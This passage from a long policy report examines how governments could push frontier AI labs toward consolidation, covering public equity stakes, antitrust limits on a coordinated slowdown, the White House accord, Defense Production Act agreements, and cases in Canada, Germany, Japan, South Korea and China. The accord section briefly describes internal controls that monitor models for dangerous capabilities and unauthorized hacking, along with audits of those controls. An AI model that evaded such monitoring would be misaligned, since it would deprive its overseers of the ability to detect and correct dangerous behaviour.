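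The bill tries to prevent that use of its power. A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would vote the shares. The president could remove members only for cause, if courts upheld that limit. The commission would have to promote "fair competition" among AI companies and could not use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competitors. A merger between two of them would end their competition, so a judge would probably find that the ban covers it. But a later Congress that wanted a single national project could remove the ban by deleting one paragraph, and the government would already hold the shares. By then the labs would also be separate companies, with no parent companies to complicate a merger.

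If the government held equal stakes in several rival labs, as OpenAI proposed, it would still have few votes, but it could profit from a merger between them. Suppose it owned 5 percent of two labs, and one bought the other for $100 billion less than it was worth. The government would gain as much on its shares in the buyer as it lost on its shares in the seller, so its return would depend on the labs' combined value and not on the price. If the merger raised that value by $200 billion because customers had fewer alternatives and paid more, the government's shares would gain $10 billion.

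Economists call this the common ownership problem, and they disagree about how much it matters. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that shared ownership by large investment funds had raised US airfares by 3 to 7 percent on the average route. Other economists reanalyzed the airline data and found no effect. An investment fund can do little besides vote and talk to managers, while the government can also decline to sue over a merger. A 5 percent holding could therefore make officials more willing to allow a merger that the labs wanted, but it would not make the labs want to merge.

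The US government has helped to combine rival technology companies before without owning shares in them. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* cites the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which the Navy and the Justice Department made possible by having General Electric, Westinghouse and Marconi pool their patents. The Navy had run Marconi's American stations during the First World War and didn't want a British-controlled company to dominate radio afterward. In 1919 General Electric set up RCA and bought out Marconi's American business. The arrangement gave General Electric a profitable near-monopoly, but the Justice Department sued to break it up in 1930, and two years later General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their RCA shares.

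### The case for public stakes and the case against

Supporters want the public to share in AI's profits. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the proposed fund could reach $7 trillion. His bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of it a year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,000 for each American. Alaska's dividend in 2025 was also $1,000. Under the same rule, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would yield about $9 a person.

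The source of the cash is unclear. According to the bill, the fund could make payments without selling its shares, but labs that spend everything they earn on computing power have no profits to distribute. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time". A tax on AI companies' income would have the same problem, though it would bring in money as soon as they made a profit.

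Sanders also argues that a few executives now decide how to build and release very powerful systems, and that public directors could block decisions that harm people. The bill would protect those directors from lawsuits if they put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The power to block harmful decisions is a stronger reason for voting shares than the dividend, because officials can otherwise act only on what a law covers and often learn of a decision after the lab has made it. But Congress could also deal with dangerous releases through a licensing law, which would apply equally to a lab in which the government owned no shares.

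DeHaven compared a government that regulates companies it partly owns to a referee with a financial stake in the teams. If an order to withdraw a model cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a public fund with 5 percent of the company would lose more than $6 billion. Officials might hesitate to issue the order. They might also favor developers in the fund over those outside it. Lincicome noted that the defense company L3Harris won two of its largest contracts three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in its rocket-motor business. That could be favoritism, or the Pentagon may have invested because it needed more rocket motors. If the government owned stakes in all the leading labs, there would be less favoritism among them but more favoritism against everyone else.

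The government also has no plan for selling its Intel shares, and nobody has set a date or a condition for a sale. Congress created a special inspector general to oversee the bailouts during the financial crisis, and the Treasury, which had taken 61 percent of General Motors, sold its last GM shares in 2013. Lincicome expects the government to keep its Intel shares because private investors would leave if it sold. The stake was worth $42 billion in July, but Intel's share price fell almost 40 percent between June and August.

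What happens to these holdings also depends on elections. *Government Equity Stakes Face Election Risks* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that market strategists saw growing risk in companies with federal stakes before the midterms, because Democrats seemed likely to win at least one house of Congress. An AI lab that gave shares to one administration could not choose who voted them under the next. Nonvoting shares would avoid much of that problem and still let the public benefit from any gains, but they would not give Sanders the control he wants.

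## Antitrust law: the labs' request to coordinate and Washington's answer

Antitrust law already gives the government a say over every large merger and most agreements between rivals, even without the merger vote that a shareholding would provide. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked for some relief from that law so the labs could slow down together. This was a rare case in which the government controlled something a developer had openly said it wanted.

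### Mergers and agreements between rivals

After companies file for a merger, the Justice Department or the FTC has 30 days to review it. If the agency has doubts, it can demand more documents, and the longer review often takes about a year. The agency then allows the deal, settles for changes to it, or sues under the Clayton Act.

Under merger guidelines from 2023, officials presume harm if a merger raises market concentration by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800. The standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. If the five leading developers each had 20 percent of the market, concentration would be 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a merger of two of them would raise it to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. The labs' lawyers would argue that the market includes many smaller developers, but they would probably start at a disadvantage.

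Two labs that wanted to merge would therefore value a friendly administration, and officials could ask for something in return. In July 2025 the media company Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview. About three weeks later the Federal Communications Commission approved Paramount's sale to Skydance, which had promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints about CBS News. The commission's chairman denied that the settlement had affected the review.

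States can sue over a merger even after federal regulators approve it. Bode reports in *antitrust reform* that after the Justice Department cleared Paramount's $111 billion purchase of Warner Bros. in June 2026, Oregon's attorney general asked for a pause and states hinted at a joint lawsuit. But any bargain over approval depends on the companies wanting to merge, because a lab that prefers to stay independent has nothing to submit for review.

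The Sherman Act of 1890 governs agreements between separate companies. Courts normally condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output without asking whether the agreements had any benefits. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

Concern for safety is not a defense to an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The government has also treated a joint slowdown in technology as an antitrust problem. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back anti-pollution equipment, and they settled. Unlike the carmakers, though, the labs would be delaying the technology that creates the hazard.

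The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984) that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary are legally incapable of conspiring with each other under the Sherman Act. OpenAI and Anthropic might break the law if they agreed to stop a training run as separate companies, but a merged company could stop one whenever it liked. This gives labs that want to slow down together a small legal reason to merge, but they would have to get the merger approved first.

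### The September request

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development. Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

Dario Amodei took up the idea over the weekend of September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed outside evaluators working inside every frontier lab, common rules for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. He also asked the government to mediate and wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

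Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the essay. Two days after it appeared, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks.

Yildirim reported that Lehane did not expect to need a waiver. Lehane pointed out that airlines share sensitive safety information, and that the Obama administration had told companies they could share information about cyberattacks. Miller agreed in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. But Lehane's precedents are about sharing information and don't clearly cover an agreement on how fast to build, so Amodei was probably right that a joint slowdown would need more protection.

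The labs approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption. Administration officials were cool or hostile. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge an exemption and said his department was there to support the president's policies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because regulation can keep new competitors out. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the labs to protect themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

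Some senators were more receptive. In July Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would protect labs that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate attempt to attach an exemption to must-pass legislation. A law limited to threats would help a lab warn its rivals about an attempt to steal model weights, but it would not obviously protect an agreement to delay the next model.

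### The consumer lawsuit

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California on behalf of a class of customers. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and Altman's reply was the acceptance. They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

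The companies can argue that public support for slowing down isn't a commitment to do it, and that each lab may decide its own pace. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost, which is difficult when the product is a better model that nobody has released. Still, the suit gives other executives a reason to say less, because plaintiffs may quote a company's request for government permission in a complaint if the company doesn't get it.

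### The White House accord

By then the administration had a voluntary arrangement for new models. In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to them. Officials then negotiated release standards with the companies, including benchmarks, timelines and rules on who gets access, according to Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

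The administration reportedly finished this framework in early August but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). The framework reportedly includes a 30-day review, during which a developer's own staff may have only limited access to the model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, since the June export order showed developers what might happen if they refused. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), staff at the federal center that tests models have since had to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

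On September 29 Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed for their companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his. Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed too. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company training frontier models should have:

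- internal controls to monitor its models, including for dangerous capabilities and unauthorized hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord creates no legal duties, and some of the companies were already doing parts of it. Amodei called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating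 ambition*).

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and on the same day Trump promised not to stifle the technology. His signature doesn't protect the companies from antitrust suits. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their joint buying of surplus gasoline. The Supreme Court ruled that this approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal procedure for granting it and the companies had not used it. The labs can probably meet about testing methods with little antitrust risk, as long as they don't discuss prices or release dates.

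The accord also assumes that the companies will remain separate, since each of them needs its own auditor and its own board committee.

### Shared limits in November

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which put more weight on legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the most advanced models. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It made that decision alone, which the Sherman Act allows.

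The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limits as safeguards improve, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers could easily game that measure.

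The legal risk depends on who sets the limit. If the labs set it themselves, they would have a shared limit and a way to check compliance, which is also what a cartel needs. If Congress set it, each lab would be obeying the law. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would hurt their rivals. OpenAI seems to recognize this distinction. Its *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, not any single lab, should make decisions about pace.

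Congress may not act soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals.

### Protected agreements under the Defense Production Act

The administration could protect some cooperation without a new law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows competitors to make voluntary agreements under government sponsorship, and it has no expiry date, unlike much of the Act.

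The president, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. The sponsoring agency then brings the companies together for meetings, with officials present and a transcript kept. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the FTC's chairman and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

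The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this process in August 2020 so that makers and distributors of medical supplies could coordinate during the pandemic. The protection it offers is much stronger than what labs can get elsewhere:

| Route | What the government does | Protection from antitrust suits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states that it has no present intention of suing | None against customers or states |
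| Registered research venture | The agencies receive notice from the companies | Courts weigh the benefits, and damages are not tripled |
| Section 708 agreement | An agency sponsors it and the attorney general approves it | A defense against federal, state and private suits |
| New exemption | Congress passes a law | Whatever Congress grants |

The defense covers only what a company does under the agreement, and the company has to prove it stayed within the terms. Sharing information about foreign hackers would fit easily. A joint slowdown would be harder to justify, because Trump would have to decide that slower progress helps national defense, and he has repeatedly described AI as a race with China.

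A joint military project might fit better. Several labs could pool chips and engineers to train one model for the Pentagon, and the government could place priority orders for the equipment. This would be real consolidation, although each lab would keep its own board and shareholders. But a lab could refuse to join, and the section wouldn't normally protect one lab's purchase of another.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

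Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the September proposals "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei was sincere but that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf doubted that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent when the company could offer them much better-paid jobs.

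Investor Gavin Baker made a more extreme claim in August, saying he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Fortune, 2026). The remark is secondhand, and predicting dominance is different from planning to merge with rivals.

Anthropic's side replied that its proposals are meant to slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. A post on X defending the company, copied by The Code, pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts developers below $500 million. The post also said the company wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and a slowdown that does not apply to developers who are catching up.

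The reply is convincing about the slowdown itself. When leading companies hold back, their smaller rivals usually gain time to catch up. Customers are harmed because they get better models later, and customers brought the suit in *Buist*.

Gomez's point about standards is stronger. The leaders could choose tests that they already pass, and fixed costs would take a larger share of small companies' revenue. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 20 percent of the revenue of a lab earning $100 million, but 0.04 percent of OpenAI's. Exempting small labs removes that burden until one becomes good enough to threaten the leaders. If that lab then sold itself to one of them, safety rules would have reduced the number of independent developers without any official asking for a merger.

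### What officials have asked the labs to do

Officials did not publicly demand a merger in any of these disputes. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to accept different contract terms, and Lutnick wanted security commitments. Trump has asked for self-policing and suggested that the government take shares. Even the commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AI to Congress in 2024 proposed long-term contracts with leading companies and did not propose combining them.

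An official could have raised a merger privately. The Justice Department might not oppose one if Trump wanted it, given Blanche's remark about supporting the president's policies. Ferguson would find it harder to explain dropping his objections, since he was suspicious of letting the same companies even coordinate.

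## Mergers with governments involved outside the United States

Ministers in Canada and Germany have openly supported a merger of two AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that governments in Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates also want AI systems that don't depend on American or Chinese companies. They usually call this sovereign AI. Most of these governments started with developers far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, so a modest amount of public money could change what those companies did.

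### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells AI to businesses and governments that want to control where their data goes. Many Germans once saw Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer, as their country's answer to OpenAI, but according to Mukherjee and Pasquini, it had given up building large language models to focus on specialized applications. A merger of the two would therefore not reduce the number of companies competing at the frontier.

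Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced the deal in Berlin on April 24, 2026. Cohere's shareholders would get about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* described it as an acquisition that the companies presented as a merger because the Canadian and German governments needed it to look like one. Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, described it in similar terms, telling Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) that "we are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere".

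The combined company was reportedly worth $20 billion, which would make Aleph Alpha's 10 percent worth $2 billion. Investors had valued Aleph Alpha at about $3 billion in 2023. Cohere's 90 percent would be worth $18 billion, more than twice its September 2025 valuation. Aleph Alpha's owners seem to have accepted a lower valuation in exchange for a share in a company with better prospects.

The first big investor was Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland and was already a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha. It committed €500 million to Cohere's next funding round. According to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026), the combined company will offer its products on STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud service. Amazon and Microsoft made much larger deals of the same kind with the American labs, combining investment with use of their cloud services.

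Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a binding agreement on September 16. The combined company will keep the Cohere name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026). One of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives will become chief operating officer, and one of its founders will become chief research officer.

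The deal needed approval from regulators. Germany can review and prohibit purchases of sensitive technology companies by buyers from outside the European Union, so its government could have vetoed this one. At the end of October, Cohere was "in the final steps" of the purchase, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026).

### What the two governments did

Canada had been helping Cohere for more than a year before the merger. In March 2025 it finalized funding of up to C$240 million for the company's C$725 million computing project (Government of Canada (2025)). That August it signed a memorandum on using Cohere's technology inside the government (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025)). Such a memorandum normally doesn't oblige the government to buy anything.

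Germany's role is less clear. In February 2026 its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, signed a declaration on AI cooperation and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Ten weeks later the companies announced their deal. The timing suggests that ministers encouraged the merger, but it doesn't show that they proposed it. The German money in the deal came from Schwarz.

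The largest sum of public money arrived after the companies had signed. On October 29 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return:

- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- at least C$1.7 billion of additional computing infrastructure in the country by the same year;
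- Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters;
- research partnerships, and continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Canada will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress as it goes, so it keeps some leverage after the first payment. None of the published commitments mentions Aleph Alpha.

According to *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026), the investment is part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion that would value Cohere at C$35.7 billion. Canada would supply about 23 percent of the money and own about 4.5 percent of the company, too little to decide most merger votes.

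The condition on headquarters matters more, because it makes Cohere less attractive to an American buyer. Soltys (2026) reports in *Why Canada invested in Cohere* that Solomon has explained the policy of taking stakes as a way to keep companies in Canada, after the country lost the chip makers Taalas and Tenstorrent. The September agreement also promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" (Cohere (2026)). If these resemble other sovereignty clauses, they will restrict who can control the company later.

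The Canadian and German governments allowed and encouraged Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge, and one of them then invested in the merged company. There is no public evidence that either government made the merger a condition of money or contracts. Canada may still have influenced the deal before it was signed. A week before the signing, The Globe and Mail reported that a group backed by the Canadian government might invest up to $3 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Both companies probably knew by then that public money was likely. But Cohere also had a commercial reason to buy Aleph Alpha, which already had government customers in Germany.

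Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, an advocacy group, criticized Ottawa for becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. A government in that position could press Cohere into another merger fairly easily, for example by delaying a payment. It would also lose money if the merger went badly.

France and Germany used a looser arrangement for Mistral, the French developer that is Cohere's closest rival outside the United States and China. Germany's digital ministry, BMDS, described a joint project in which Mistral and the German software company SAP would supply AI to public administrations. A board chaired by French and German ministers would steer the work, and other European suppliers could join. Mistral and SAP are in different businesses and would stay separate. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, so it could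 raise capital without merging.

### Japan's joint company and South Korea's contest

Japan came closer to creating a single national developer. Since 2024 its economy ministry has paid part of the computing costs of many competing Japanese developers through a program called GENIAC. In December 2025 Japanese media reported that the ministry also planned to give about ¥1 trillion (more than $6 billion) over five years to one new company. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI developer, would be among its founders. It would start with about 100 engineers and build a model with a trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers).

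In April 2026 SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony reportedly set up a company for this purpose, with the control of robots and other machines as a main goal.

SoftBank and NEC, which had each trained their own language models, consolidated by pooling work in a shared project. The founders remain separate companies and can all keep developing AI on their own. The government's offer was generous compared with what any Japanese developer was spending on models, and companies could join without giving up their independence. The US government could easily let companies in a joint project stay independent, but an offer as generous relative to American developers' spending would be very expensive.

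In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry picked five teams to compete to build national models: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. They would share about 530 billion won ($390 million) of support, mostly chips, data and help with hiring. Their models were supposed to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry would test the teams about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained.

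Each team was a consortium. SK Telecom's included the game company Krafton and the chip designer Rebellions. As in the US export packages, the partners mostly did different things and remained separate companies.

In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams instead of one. NC AI had scored lowest, and Naver Cloud failed a test of originality because part of its model used weights from Qwen, Alibaba's Chinese model family. The ministry then reopened a place, but Naver and NC AI declined to try again, and the startup Motif Technologies took it in February.

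The ministry could have told the losing teams to join the winners, but it didn't. Naver lost its subsidized chips but remained one of the country's largest internet companies, with its own money and models. A contest like this can reduce the number of developers the state supports, but it does much less to reduce the number that exist, unless the losers can't survive without the subsidy.

### China keeps its developers separate

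China is the hardest test for the idea that a stronger state would merge its labs, because its officials have tools that Commerce and the Pentagon lack:

- **Shares.** In 2021 a state fund took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with one of its three board seats. City funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into the developer Zhipu in March 2025.
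- **Chips.** In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing has also decided company by company who may import Nvidia's stronger H200.
- **Travel.** Officials advised leading AI researchers in early 2025 to avoid trips to the United States, and some employees of the developer DeepSeek reportedly had to hand in their passports.
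- **Release.** A developer has to register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public.

With these tools, Beijing could severely hinder a lab that refused to merge. It could well have used its H200 decisions to press for mergers, because Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and have few good substitutes. In January 2026, however, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the first purchases for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together, more than 400,000 chips in all. Those three companies compete directly with one another, and DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot also remain separate companies.

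Beijing has merged companies in other industries. In 2015 it combined the country's two big train makers, CNR and CSR, which had been underbidding each other for foreign contracts. The state owned both, whereas the leading AI developers are mostly private, and several have foreign shareholders.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that China steers its AI labs instead of nationalizing them because a takeover would damage what makes them useful. A nationalized lab could lose its best researchers and respond more to bureaucrats than to customers, and might then fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. In this account, the state builds data centers, sets standards and buys services around private companies, and rarely needs to own them. Official doctrine commits the Communist Party to supporting both public and private business,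 and a 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed that.

The argument fits the evidence, though Chinese leaders have criticized some of the competition. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. A month later an official at the state planning agency warned against "disorderly competition" in AI. Both were criticizing local governments for copying each other's projects, and neither called for fewer national labs.

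The same essay lists events that could change Beijing's mind, including a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, or a lab that became indispensable and then resisted guidance. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would tighten licensing and mandate government access before seizing any lab.

The Chinese government has been firmer about mergers with foreigners. In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay more than $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. Chinese officials opened a review and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal. Like Canada's condition on Cohere's headquarters, the order kept a developer out of American control.

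On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. A company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but not to serve foreign users through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt. Because many Chinese labs reach foreign users by publishing their weights, the controls would give officials less leverage over them than the chip approvals do. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

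### Do poor developers and public customers lead to mergers?

The cases suggest that states manage to combine AI developers when the developers are short of capital and the state is a major customer. The part about capital looks plausible given the difference in scale. The amounts below come from each developer's latest large fundraising, except Zhipu's, which come from its January 2026 stock market listing.

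| Developer | Amount raised | Valuation | Government's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Up to $5 billion | $25.5 billion | Canada is buying up to 4.5 percent |
| Mistral | €3 billion | €21 billion | Ministers steer its joint project with SAP |
| Zhipu | About $0.6 billion | About $6.6 billion | City funds hold shares |
| OpenAI | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | Customer; has discussed a 5 percent stake |
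| Anthropic | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | Customer; in court with the Pentagon |

Cohere's revenue last year was $240 million, according to Deutscher, and Canada's investment of about $1.14 billion is almost five times that. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so a government would have to offer it around $60 billion to matter as much.

But a shortage of capital didn't reliably lead to mergers. Korean startups such as Upstage had far less money than Cohere, and their government made them compete with each other. Chinese labs were short of chips, and Beijing supplied several of them at once. Of all these countries, only Canada and Germany had two developers merge, and one of the two had already stopped competing at the frontier. Governments' goals seem to have mattered at least as much as developers' lack of money. South Korea wanted the best model a contest could produce,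 and Japan wanted its big manufacturers involved.

The second half of the theory, about public customers, is weaker. Cohere has about 300 customers, and the ones Dina names include Bell Canada, Fujitsu, the banks RBC and TD, and the accounting firm PwC. Government sales were a reason to buy Aleph Alpha, but they were mostly sales Cohere hoped to make. Neither Canada nor Germany had anything like the Pentagon's position in the 1990s, when it was the main buyer of the merging contractors' products.

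Government ownership predicts mergers better than government purchasing does. In October 2025 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and the oil company Aramco, which the state also controls, agreed in outline to pool their AI businesses in Humain. Only the managers had to be persuaded. China's train makers were in the same position, and American labs would be too under Sanders's bill if Congress removed the bill's ban on coordination.

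Public money can also discourage consolidation. Small labs that ran out of cash in the United States, such as Inflection and Adept, ended up inside Microsoft and Amazon. Cohere is less likely to be absorbed by a larger company because it has C$1.6 billion from Ottawa and has promised to keep its headquarters in Canada.

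## Private capital and political spending as defenses

Cohere accepted conditions attached to funding from the Canadian government. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised many times as much from private investors, so a government would find it much harder to buy concessions from them. Their executives and backers have also put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections, partly to win allies in Congress.

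### What the two labs have, and what they lose

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. Its shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the shares were 45 percent above the offer price by December 4. That implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion.

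Before its listing, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Its October filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but Mowshowitz explained that the loss came almost entirely from accounting. Anthropic had borrowed by issuing notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it paid no cash.

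OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's target, partly because customers were unenthusiastic about its new model, GPT-6.2. These figures call for some caution because companies calculate annualized revenue differently. OpenAI combines its subscription income with a forecast of how much customers will use its products, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

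In the third quarter OpenAI took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. Landymore put the operating loss at $13.5 billion. Most of the difference is probably share-based pay, which adjusted figures usually leave out.

The biggest outside investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also sell them chips or cloud services. OpenAI's largest round, $122 billion in March 2026, came mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 in a round led by Coatue, a New York investment firm, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi, has invested in both.

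### How money helps a lab say no

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, or about $123 million a day. Its 2025 Pentagon agreement is worth at most $200 million, which would cover less than two days of that.

Cash also gives a company time to fight the government in court. With $131 billion in the bank, Anthropic could lose the revenue that the Pentagon's measures threatened and keep paying its lawyers until the courts ruled.

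Anthropic's listing adds a legal obstacle. Delaware law generally requires directors who sell control of a company to seek the best price they can reasonably get. Shareholders who vote against a cash merger can also ask a court to decide what their shares were worth. If officials pressed Anthropic to sell itself to a rival at the $83 offer price while the shares traded at $120, shareholders would lose 31 percent of their shares' market value, and thousands of them, including pension funds, would have reason to sue.

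These rights do more to get shareholders a good price than to keep the company independent. A government that arranged a generous price would satisfy most shareholders, and few would go to court to keep Anthropic separate. Both labs are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated mission against shareholders' financial interests. A board could cite the mission to refuse a very good offer or, if frightened, to accept a poor one.

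The founders' control protects Anthropic's independence better. Together with the employees, they can overrule even the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Mowshowitz noted.

### How the money could run short

OpenAI needs investors to keep buying its shares. In early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought. The $11 billion it reportedly raised in November was probably part of that round.

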